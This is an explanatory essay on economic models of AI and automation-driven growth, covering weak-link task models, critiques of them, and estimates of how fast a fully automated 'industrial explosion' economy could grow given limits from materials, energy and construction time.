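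In this account, automating a task brings hardly any immediate gain, because a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had improved as fast as they did, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. The economy would now have almost unlimited capacity in the tasks that machines already did in 1950, but all the other tasks would limit its output.

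The estimate depends on how many tasks firms automated, which official statistics don't record. Jones and Tonetti therefore used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes reports. For car making, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks, such as fitting windscreens and managing the factory, and to estimate, at ten-year intervals from 1957 to 2017, how much of each task machines did. For business as a whole, the automated share rises from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated an average of 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

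Using ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is an ingenious way to fill a gap in the data, but the result depends heavily on that estimate. If the true rate was half as high, machines may have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. Up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth could then have come from other sources. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but this would not reveal errors that ChatGPT makes every time.

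### Simulating the future

The simulations add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. In one scenario, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, which Jones calls Moore's law everywhere.

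If the historical pattern continues, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075. In the March 2026 version, people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be with steady 2% growth. If Moore's law applies everywhere, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and it explodes before 2060 if machines eventually do every task.

The figures change from version to version. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gain by 2060 in the historical scenario at 19% and warned that the numbers were likely to change. Jones's May slides put it at 15%. The faster scenario changed much more between the March version and the May slides, with projected growth in 2040 rising from just under 10% to 13% and projected income in 2050 rising from 7.4 to 23.5 times its old trend. The broad pattern of slow acceleration has held, but the dates and sizes are too unstable to use as forecasts. The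 faster scenario also has growth of more than 4% a year from the start of the simulation in 2020, and nothing like that has happened.

Jones and Tonetti offer an approximation for how strong the feedback is:

*Φ* ≈ (*h* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *g*

Here *h* is how fast people get better at their tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year, *x* is the rate of automation, and *g* is the economy's initial growth rate of 3%. Growth keeps accelerating if *Φ* is above 1 and eventually settles down if it is below 1. In the historical scenario, *x* = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, so *Φ* is just under 1. With *x* at 4%, as in the computer industry, *Φ* is about 2.

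The historical scenario is therefore close to the dividing line, and changing σ can move it to either side. If nothing else changed, *Φ* would be 1.3 at σ = 0.5 and about 0.9 at σ = 0.2. The evidence isn't enough to determine which of these σ values is right.

Long-run growth also depends on whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may stay human for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the historical scenario, these two futures look almost identical for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from today's growth figures which one to expect.

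### What happens to the workers AI replaces?

The examples of unlimited software and unlimited cognitive work hold the number of people in every other job constant, as if the programmers and accountants whom AI replaced stopped working. Many would look for other jobs, and more people would then be doing the tasks that limit output.

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks that have to be done in fixed proportions, and 100 workers, one for each task. Machines then become able to do 95 of the tasks in unlimited quantities. If the 95 displaced workers stop working, output doesn't rise, because the other five tasks get done no faster. If they spread out evenly over those five tasks, each task has 20 workers instead of one, and output rises 20-fold.

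The gain is larger if plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0.5, output is

*Y* = 1 / (0.95/∞ + 0.05/20) = 400

One factor of 20 comes from the extra workers and the other from the abundance of everything else. In general, if machines do a share *β* of the tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *β*))^(1/(1−σ)).

| | Displaced workers stop working | Displaced workers move to the last 5% of tasks |
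|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | No gain | 20-fold |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| σ = 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Today's economy would gain less, because machines already do many tasks. If they do 81%, as ChatGPT estimated, people concentrate on the other 19%. Automating all but 5% of tasks would put 3.8 times as many workers on each remaining task. Even with that 5% left to people, output would rise 3.8-fold if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and about 25-fold at σ = 0.5, using capital's 42% share of income in 2023.

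The same correction raises the estimate for cognitive work. Assuming that cognitive workers earn half of all wages and everyone earns the same, half of all workers do cognitive work. If AI did all of that work and they moved to other jobs, the number of workers in those jobs would double. GDP would then rise by about 48% at σ = 0.3 instead of 19%.

Such moves would take time and money. An accountant would need training to become an electrician, and some people would retire instead of retraining. Workers who did switch would also need equipment. Twenty surgeons who share one operating theatre can't do 20 times as many operations as one surgeon. In Kording and Marinescu's model, displaced workers crowd into physical jobs while the amount of physical equipment stays the same. In their main simulation, wages first rise as AI makes the economy more productive and then fall as the crowding gets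 worse. They suggest investing in physical capital to equip the newcomers.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations already account for this objection by letting workers move between tasks. Growth still accelerates slowly in them because machines take over the remaining tasks slowly.

### How fast could the remaining tasks disappear?

Critics of the weak-link model mostly dispute that assumption. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects capable robots sooner. It predicts that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, while Jones's slower scenarios imply that this won't happen until the 2040s or later. It also notes that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI that can learn many different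 tasks.

That criticism of the data is fair, but it doesn't establish the date of 2030. Bayesian Investor's evidence is mostly how quickly AI has mastered cognitive tasks, along with research showing that robots are becoming more dexterous. Today's general-purpose robots still fail too often for most factories. Jones uses self-driving cars as a warning. They performed well in a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, an American defence agency, but more than 20 years later they still drive only a small share of journeys. However, driverless taxis do show that a weak link can eventually be overcome.

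Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. This is slightly overstated, because if energy became the weak link, σ would still determine how much output an economy could get by using more of everything else. Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030. The essay argues more persuasively that an economy could expand very quickly without automating everything, since factories can build other factories even if only people can comfort patients or play professional football.

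In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies can direct research at whatever is holding them back. Weak links would then attract the most research. For example, if a shortage of electricians stopped builders from finishing houses, electricians' pay would rise, and so would the reward for inventing a robot that could wire a wall.

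High rewards do not guarantee success, though. For decades, builders have had good reason to save labour, yet official figures show that productivity in American construction has fallen. Some tasks may be so hard to automate that they remain weak links despite people's efforts.

Coey also proposes two changes that would let AI do more in the model. One would let AI speed up AI research in particular, which the model can't represent because it treats all ideas alike. The other would add digital workers, whose numbers companies could increase by buying more computing power, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. Both changes would probably speed up growth in cognitive work, but neither would remove a physical weak link unless digital workers could control capable machines.

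Jones and Tonetti's model could also be changed to let people and AI work on a task together. As it stands, better machines never make a person faster at their own task. Yet an electrician whose phone identifies every cable in an old wall might finish in half the time. If such help were common, software could raise physical output before any robot replaced a worker. Each worker's gain would still be limited, because even perfect instructions can't make anyone pull cable faster than their hands allow.

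Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model with them. No simulation yet shows how much these changes would matter together.

### What if robots did the physical work?

In Kording and Marinescu's equation, the ceiling on total output is proportional to physical output, *P*. When *τ* and σ are both 0.5, the ceiling is 2*P*. If physical output grew by 3% a year, an economy with unlimited intelligence would also grow by 3% a year. If physical output doubled every year, so would total output. Intelligence saturation therefore limits growth only to the extent that something else limits the growth of physical output.

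In their model, people limit physical output. That output comes from equipment and labour, again with a σ of 0.6, so adding equipment to a fixed workforce brings diminishing returns. Kording and Marinescu think robots will change this only slowly. They cite ARK Invest figures showing that the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. That is about 5% a year, far slower than the fall in the price of AI.

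But better software could let the same $20,000 arm do more kinds of work, which in the model would mean a higher elasticity between machines and people in physical work. Smarter software could therefore raise the ceiling that physical work imposes on it, but the model excludes this possibility because it holds the elasticity fixed.

Partial automation would raise the ceiling on physical output by a limited amount. If people did all physical work at first and robots then took over 90% of the tasks, people could concentrate on the remaining tenth. With the tasks still done in fixed proportions, output could rise tenfold before the number of people limited it again. If robots could do the last tenth too, labour would no longer set a ceiling, and growth would depend on how quickly factories could build more robots and whether they could get enough energy and materials.

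## How fast could an economy of automated factories grow?

If machines could do all the work and the economy reinvested nearly everything it made, physical output could probably double every one to two years. Economists and AI researchers call such growth an industrial explosion. It would need no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers, because automated factories could build more automated factories. But today's robots are far from being able to do every necessary job.

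### When machines supply the labour

Economists often describe production with the equation

*Y* = *A* · *K*^*α* · *L*^(1−*α*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is machines and buildings, *L* is labour, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is capital's share of income. In American business, that share averaged about 0.35 between 1950 and 2023. At that value, doubling the machines with the same number of workers raises output by only 27% (2^0.35 = 1.27). A second doubling costs twice as much as the first and again adds 27%. Eventually the whole investment budget goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless technology improves.

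If machines can do the workers' jobs, *L* grows along with *K*. Twice as many machines then make twice as much, and the equation becomes

*Y* = *A* · *K*

Economists call this the AK model. If the economy reinvests a share *s* of its output and a fraction *d* of its capital wears out each year, it grows at the rate *g* = *sA* − *d*, which doesn't fall as the economy gets bigger.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that returns could even increase. Twice as many factories make twice as many products, and if the larger population of AIs also finds any way to run the factories better, output more than doubles. The essay notes that capital has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution but earns only about a quarter of all income, so more machines alone can't explain most past growth. The first equation predicts this for an economy that depends on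 human workers.

Land once held growth back in a similar way. *Explosive growth from substitution* discusses a 2025 model of British history by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, and attributes much of the acceleration during the Industrial Revolution to a falling dependence on land. A cotton mill needs far less land than a farm with the same income. This suggests that growth can speed up when an economy becomes less dependent on a fixed input. The British case is weak evidence of how fast an automated economy would grow, because Britain still needed workers and never came close to doubling its output in a year.

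### A first estimate from manufacturing

In 2022, American manufacturers' value added (sales minus bought-in inputs) was about 48% of the value of their buildings and equipment. If 10% of this capital wore out each year, labour were free and all value added went into new factories, manufacturing would grow at a rate of 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38 a year and double in about 1.8 years (ln 2 / 0.38).

This estimate leaves out the cost of robots and computers. The mines, steelworks and power stations that supply the factories would also have to expand, and a power station needs far more capital per dollar of output than most factories do. The estimate also doesn't account for how much of manufacturing makes food, clothes and medicines, which can't be used to build new factories.

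Other omissions make the estimate too low. Many factories are idle at night and on weekends, when robots could keep working. If manufacturers got 60% more output from the same equipment, value added would be 77% of capital and the doubling time would fall to about a year.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar (2025) expect physical growth to go through three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over their work in automated factories, and finally very small machines build almost any structure that physics allows.

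The tenfold gain expected from AI-directed workers is the hardest part of the forecast to believe. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Suppose AI brought every plant up to that level, and the physical workforce doubled because half of all workers moved from offices to physical jobs. If the new workers had equipment to use, output would triple (1.5 × 2). Better designs and production methods would have to more than triple it again within a few years. The only large study of AI in American factories found that plants became less productive at first, though it covered much weaker AI.

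The later stages don't depend on that gain. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year at first, using current physical technology and AI that does all the thinking. The manufacturing figures above imply a similar rate if factories run for longer hours. Epoch AI's 2025 study of humanoid robot supply chains, as summarised in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, suggests that production could double every 10 to 16 months, judging by more mature kinds of robot, and that makers could plausibly build 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared. This is weaker support for a one-year doubling time, because a small industry can grow quickly by buying parts from a much larger economy, whereas automated factories would eventually have to make all the parts themselves.

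Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start later and run more slowly than the growth of AI software, and there are good reasons to agree. AI already writes most of the leading AI companies' code, while general-purpose robots still fail at most tasks they haven't been shown. A company can install a better model in all its data centres within days, but it has to build each better robot from metal and motors on an assembly line. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts that rapid technical progress will come first and produce the robots that later make industrial growth self-sustaining.

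Industrial growth could be more dependable than software progress, even if it is slower. In the Forethought podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in industry than in software. Software improves through research, which may get harder with each step, whereas building an identical second factory doubles output without any new ideas.

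### Von Neumann's growth rate

A real economy has hundreds of industries that supply each other, and the slowest can hold back the rest. In 1937, John von Neumann published a way to find the fastest steady growth that such an economy can keep up. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a lecture on the model, describes the economy as a set of activities that turn some goods into others. The task is to find how much of each activity to run so that, for every good,

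amount produced ≥ *G* × amount used

with the growth factor *G* as large as possible.

A two-good economy shows how this works. In one year, a machine and two tonnes of steel can produce three machines (the original and two new ones). A machine can instead make four tonnes of steel in a year. If the economy starts with 100 machines and 100 tonnes of steel, it should use 50 machines for each job. The first 50 use all the steel to make 100 new machines. The other 50 make 200 tonnes of steel and remain usable. The economy now has 200 machines and 200 tonnes of steel, so *G* is 2. It can't grow faster by using 80 machines to make machines, because they would need 160 tonnes of steel.

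The model requires that the economy can produce every good it uses. Human labour doesn't meet this condition because factories can't make workers, but capable robots would. Von Neumann showed that the economy has an equilibrium in which the growth factor equals the interest factor. If output doubled every year, the interest rate would therefore be about 100% a year after inflation, which would give the economy's owners a strong reason to reinvest.

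### Binder's calculation

Binder applied this method to the United States. The main data are the 2017 input-output tables, which record, for example, how much electricity an aluminium smelter buys. Other official figures show what buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out. Binder added roads, water systems and public power plants, which raised the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The calculation finds the highest growth rate *g* at which 398 industries satisfy

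*x* = *Ux* + *Dx* + *gCx*

The list *x* gives the output of each industry. *Ux* is what the industries use up, such as steel and electricity, *Dx* is the capital needed to replace what wears out, and *gCx* is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. Households get nothing, so the resulting growth rate is an upper limit for these production methods.

Robots and computers then replace the workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series in which Binder sets out the method, assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000. It works almost around the clock and does the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, that work is worth about $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. Binder thinks specialised machines such as driverless lorries would be cheaper, and uses humanoids as a cautious assumption.

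The thinking takes place in data centres. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second, the central figure in a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. On that assumption, a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers, partly because it can run around the clock, while people work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, which is less than $3,300 per worker replaced.

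Growth also depends on how many hours the equipment runs. The table gives annual growth rates under different assumptions about working hours and the cost of replacing labour.

| Use of equipment | Free labour | Central costs | Tenfold costs | Doubling time at central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
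| Around the clock, with normal stoppages | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| Every hour of the week, no stoppages | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Binder's main result is a central growth rate of 0.788 per year, before rounding, for factories running around the clock. At that rate, output doubles in about 10.6 months (ln 2 / 0.788). Binder expects robots to do somewhat better because they could repair machines and change tools faster than people, though some stoppages would remain. If machines wore out in proportion to their use, the rate would be about 0.76.

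The rate is much higher than the 0.38 from the manufacturing estimate. Longer hours explain part of the gap, and the choice of industries explains much of the rest. Binder's economy stops making most consumer goods and concentrates on the capital that factories need. About half of that capital, by value, is buildings and other structures, and construction companies own little equipment relative to the value of what they build.

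With a six-week payback for robots, the economy would still take longer than six weeks to double, because a robot also needs a factory, machine tools and materials to work with, and those make up most of the cost of expanding. Even free labour would raise the main growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85.

Much more expensive robots and computing would slow growth more. A tenfold increase in these costs lowers the main growth rate by about 40%, from 0.79 to 0.46, although Binder's article for general readers says it would not significantly affect growth. Output would still grow very fast, doubling every 18 months, but after five years it would be about 10 times its starting level instead of 51 times.

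Costs could also be ten times as high. Binder says humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although a few simpler models sell for $20,000 or less. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed a hundred times the central estimate, the computing for each worker would cost about $330,000, more than ten times the price of the robot. But the price of running AI has been falling very fast, so a high initial cost might not last long.

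Other rich countries give similar results. Binder used less detailed data for 18 of them and assumed free labour and today's working hours. Excluding Britain and Ireland because of data problems, the average growth rate was 0.54 a year, or a doubling in 1.3 years. Germany had the lowest rate, at 0.39, and the United States was at the average.

### From steady growth to acceleration

Growth at Binder's rate would be steady, but it would accelerate if, as the experience curve predicts, factories got cheaper as the economy built more of them.

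For example, if each doubling of output reduced the capital needed per unit by 10%, each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Costs on a typical experience curve fall by 20% per doubling, and about 10% remains if only half of that decline comes from experience. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 10.8 and the third 9.7. The economy would reach a thousand times its original size after about 6.5 years, instead of the 10 it would take if every doubling took 12 months, and by then it would be doubling every four months. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into the next three and a half years. That is impossible, so the curve must flatten at some point.

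*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result without experience curves. In its model, production generates data, and data lets machines take over more tasks. If the amount of capital stays fixed, growth eventually stops however much data piles up. If the economy also builds more capital, output becomes infinite in a finite time. This happens whenever technology improves with output as

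*A* = *Y*^*ω*

for any *ω* above zero. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^*ω*. An *ω* of 0.15 gives the same acceleration as the 10% curve.

The formula doesn't predict how long the acceleration would last. As with single products, it could start slowly, and the cost of materials and energy could slow it later.

Experience alone could hardly take an economy to the third stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe. In the podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. To shorten the doubling time from a year to a week, the capital needed per unit of output would have to fall by a factor of about 50. If it fell by 20% with each doubling of output, that would take about 18 doublings, and output would grow to more than 200,000 times its starting level. If it fell by 10%, output would have to grow to almost 200 billion times its starting level.

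Weekly doublings would therefore probably need new kinds of machine. Small machines could copy themselves faster, because their parts move shorter distances and each copy needs little material. Some bacteria can copy themselves in less than an hour, so fast physical replication is possible in principle. But nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials and then build useful things. Research by advanced AI might get us one sooner, but we can't use the cost records of cars or solar panels to estimate when.

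### Other models of full automation

Many economic models allow explosive growth once machines can replace people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews these models and notes that growth driven by capital usually requires capital to be a good substitute for labour (an elasticity of substitution, σ, above 1). *Data-Driven Automation* shows that such growth is possible even if σ starts below 1. Machines and people complement each other at any given level of automation, but as machines take over more tasks, fewer remain in which the supply of workers limits output.

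Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), simulates the whole path to full automation. Companies invest in chips and research, which gives AI developers more computing power. This lets AI do more tasks and supplies more digital workers for each one. Output rises, and part of it pays for more chips. An imaginary planner sets investment to maximize people's consumption over time.

*GATE* includes several limits on growth that the AK model lacks. Expanding quickly costs extra, so the economy can't build unlimited factories at once. Users can add an input that nobody can produce, such as land, and can choose whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or stop working. They can also make investors uncertain about how much computation full automation requires, which should make them invest less.

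The model has a serious gap for studying factories, though, because it doesn't distinguish manual tasks from cognitive ones. It therefore can't represent a period in which AI does nearly all office work while robots still struggle with cables and cloth. It also leaves out technical progress unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* says the model was built for broad insights, not precise forecasts. The views it addresses range from Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years to forecasts of more than 30% growth every year.

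*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates physical work from cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is that physical skills that are easy for people are often harder for machines than mathematics or chess. In the model, automating physical work takes much more computing power than automating cognitive work. In a numerical example, workers' share of income falls to about half once AI does all the cognitive work, stays there for a long time, and reaches zero by year 100, after machines have taken over the physical work too. The dates depend on illustrative numbers, but the example shows how physical work could take decades longer to automate than cognitive work, even in an economy that is eventually fully automated.

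*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds a condition that the engineering calculations omit, that somebody has to pay for the new machines. If the owners of automated factories save $60 billion a year but continuing to automate costs $90 billion, the other $30 billion must come from elsewhere, such as workers' savings, which automation may shrink by reducing wages. Breakaway comes when savings from machine and AI income cover the full cost of continuing to automate. An economy could have all the necessary technology and still not have reached that point.

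The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticizes the AK family of models and traces explosive growth forecasts by Davidson and others to it. The paper agrees that AI will greatly speed up science, but predicts far lower growth rates than those forecasts do. Critics of the AK model are right that constant returns are an assumption. Binder's tables don't test it, because the calculation is itself an AK model with 398 industries. The tables only supply the numbers, and the calculation assumes that an industry ten times as large would need ten times the inputs.

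### Can machines do every job?

The most important assumption is complete automation. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that automation won't be complete. This is partly true. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, who forecast growth of 3.5% a year, imagined AI that surpassed people at most tasks, not all. But they may also have expected regulation or consumers' choices to slow growth, and they forecast GDP, not physical output.

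Binder makes a reasonable case that AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the 1940s, and surgeons operate through robot arms. Amputees have farmed and welded with simple split-hook hands that have no sense of touch. Robots' bodies may therefore already be good enough for much factory work, even though their control is not.

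But remote control was worth using mainly where a person couldn't be present, so these examples don't show that a robot can work as fast as someone on the spot. A growing economy also needs machines that can run for months with few failures. Current AI can do much remote work while robots remain unreliable, which suggests that progress in other abilities doesn't automatically bring physical skill. However, Binder's argument is about AI that can do all remote work, which doesn't exist yet.

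Growth could be fast even without full automation. In the earlier example of displaced workers, output could grow 20-fold with people still doing one task in 20. At the main growth rate, that would take less than four years. Growth would then slow sharply unless machines could do the remaining tasks.

A reader who recommended Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because the growth rate is conditional on full automation, and the tables contain no evidence about when, or whether, full automation will come.

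### Would factories still use the same inputs?

Binder's calculation assumes that robots and computers replace workers, but that the other inputs for each product stay the same. A tonne of steel, for example, takes the same ore, power and equipment however large the economy gets. This assumption makes the growth estimate too low in one respect. American companies chose their methods when labour was expensive, so they bought a lot of equipment to save on wages. If robots were cheap, it would often make sense to use more robot labour and less of the other equipment. Factories without people could also do without canteens, car parks and many offices.

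Fixed recipes can also make the result too high. A robot might need parts to arrive in exact positions, which takes more fixtures and sensors than a person needs. Workers often improvise when a part is missing or slightly wrong, but an automated plant might have to keep spare machines instead. The tables don't include this extra equipment because they describe factories run by people. The savings are probably larger than the extra costs if AI is as capable as the calculation assumes.

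### Do dollars measure machines?

Input-output tables record dollars, not tonnes or kilowatt-hours. Binder argues that they are detailed enough to track physical quantities closely, and the method has had successes. In 1945, its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But he was forecasting five years ahead, for an economy that still made mostly the same things.

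Growth estimates based on dollar values can be badly distorted. Binder's method gives Ireland a growth rate of 1.14, the highest of any country, because multinational companies record profits there that they earned with factories elsewhere. Binder therefore leaves Ireland out. Other countries' figures may still contain smaller distortions of the same kind, because a company that charges high prices appears to produce a lot with little equipment.

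Another problem is that Binder uses official figures for the net value of capital, which subtract past depreciation and can make the implied growth rate too high. Suppose a machine costs $100 new, works equally well for ten years and then breaks. In a factory with machines of every age, the average one is half worn out, so the accounts value it at $50. If it yields $40 a year after materials, the accounts show $40 of output and $10 of depreciation for every $50 of capital, which implies a growth rate of 0.6. But every new machine costs $100, so an economy that built only such machines would grow at about 0.39.

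The error disappears if a machine's output falls as fast as its value. Real equipment probably lies in between, so Binder's rates may be too high, though it is hard to say by how much. The level of detail matters too. Binder got 0.71 instead of 0.79 when using 71 industries instead of 398, because broad averages hide the industries that can expand most cheaply. But the official capital figures cover only about 70 industries, so many of the 398 share the same ratio of capital to output.

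### An economy that mostly builds

The main growth rate also applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries, which is very different from today's.

| Industry | Share of output today, % | Share in Binder's fastest-growing economy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7 | 19.5 |
| Machinery | 1.1 | 17.1 |
| Primary metals | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Electronics | 1.1 | 6.4 |
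| Motor vehicles | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Robots | – | 1.4 |
| Data centres | – | 0.5 |

The first six industries would grow from about a tenth of output to more than 60%. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, because prices would change as the economy did. The economy would take several years to reach this mix, and output would grow more slowly until then.

The data are also less reliable for such a different mix. Machinery affects the result more than anything except construction, and its share would rise about 16-fold. The figures for what machinery makers need come from a small industry whose suppliers of bearings, castings and electronic parts have spare capacity. An industry many times larger might get cheaper parts through mass production, or it might have to build plants for components that machinery makers now buy from a few specialists abroad. Binder assumes no foreign trade,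 so the automated economy has to make those components itself, with the ratio of equipment to output that American firms had in 2017.

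## What would slow the growth of an automated economy?

Costlier raw materials, construction time and people's consumption would all slow an automated economy, but probably not to anything like today's growth rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling in less than 11 months. After allowing for all three, it arrives at 0.32, or a doubling in 2.2 years. The first doubling would take longer, because few of today's factories make the equipment that other factories need. Voters, governments and shortages of particular goods, such as advanced chips, could delay it further.

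### Metals and fuels

Mining companies usually dig up the best deposits first. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and now averages about 0.5%, so miners have to crush four times as much rock for each tonne of metal.

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. An economy with twice as many buildings and machines of the same kinds would need another 800 million tonnes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that miners would by then be working ore with 0.37% copper and would need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne as today. They would need 2 times as much for an economy five times today's size and 3.3 times as much for one ten times today's size.

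The last of these figures is probably too low. An economy ten times the size of today's that used copper as we do now would need about 8 billion tonnes, but geologists put total resources, including undiscovered ones, at 5 to 6 billion. In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, most of the copper atoms are locked inside common minerals, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would have to switch to aluminium, which is plentiful. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much.

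More expensive metals would hardly slow growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77.

Oil is a bigger problem. Companies have already extracted about half of the oil recoverable with today's technology. Doubling the world's buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, and an economy five times as large would need more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

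The table shows how the maximum growth rate depends on the energy supply.

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's mix at today's costs | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Today's mix, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
| All nuclear, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| All solar with four hours of batteries, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
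| The same, at 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

The solar figures are too optimistic about storage, because four hours of batteries can't keep a factory running through a winter night. Binder accepted this point when a reader raised it. The calculation also assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel. That is reasonable for a car, whose engine wastes most of its fuel as heat, but switching a gas furnace to electricity would save much less. But a real grid would combine several sources, which reduces the need for storage, and batteries are getting cheaper quickly.

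Energy would eventually set a firm limit on growth. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while sunlight reaches the Earth at about 170,000 terawatts. If energy use doubled every year, it would match all of that sunlight in about 13 years. Waste heat would become a serious problem after six or seven doublings, when energy use reached about a hundred times today's level and warmed the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. It would make the planet unlivable before the 13 years were up. Output therefore couldn't keep doubling every year on Earth for even two decades unless each unit of it came to need far less energy.

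### Waiting for buildings

The faster an economy grows, the more construction time adds to the real cost of a factory. Suppose a company puts $100 million of materials and equipment into a factory that takes two years to build. These arrive gradually, so on average they are tied up for about a year before the factory opens. In an economy that grows 3% a year, the company could have turned the same resources into $103 million in that year by using them elsewhere, so the delay adds 3% to the factory's real cost. In an economy that doubles every year, it could have turned them into $200 million, so the delay adds 100%.

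*The AI Industrial Explosion* accounts for the cost of waiting by increasing the amount of capital each industry needs. Slower growth lowers that cost, so Binder repeats the calculation until the growth rate and the cost of waiting are consistent.

| Construction time | Average wait | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 3 months | 0.73 | 0.9 years |
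| 1 year | 6 months | 0.68 | 1.0 year |
| 2 years | 1 year | 0.60 | 1.2 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 0.49 | 1.4 years |

The time it takes to build factories and to ship and install machines would slow growth. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. Robots that worked through the night might match that regularly. With an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment, and with mining and fuel costs doubled, the growth rate is 0.59 per year, or a doubling in 1.2 years.

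The economy could also switch to cheap, disposable infrastructure. In an interview with Forethought, Binder discusses why fast growth favours it. At an interest rate of 59% a year, a building's earnings after its tenth year would make up less than 0.3% of its present value. A shed that took three months to build and lasted ten years would be a better investment than a solid building that took two years and lasted fifty. But nobody knows how to build a nuclear power station or a chip plant as quickly as a shed, and the nuclear growth rate of 0.50 leaves out construction time.

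### The wrong mix of industries

All these growth rates assume that the economy already has the best mix of industries for growth. It doesn't, and changing the mix would take several years.

Suppose an economy has 100 factories, of which 96 make consumer goods and 4 make factory equipment. Each equipment factory can supply one new factory a year. If every new factory also makes equipment, the number of equipment factories doubles annually, from 4 to 8, 16 and then 32. But the total number of factories rises only to 104 after one year, 112 after two and 128 after three. It reaches 200 after 4.7 years, then 400 only a year and a half later, because by then most factories make equipment.

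Binder modelled this transition for the United States with 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more, without letting living standards fall. The machinery and metals industries double within months. Electricity generation grows more slowly because it is already a large industry and each power station takes a lot of equipment to build. Since every industry needs electricity, Binder treats it as the best single measure of the whole economy's size.

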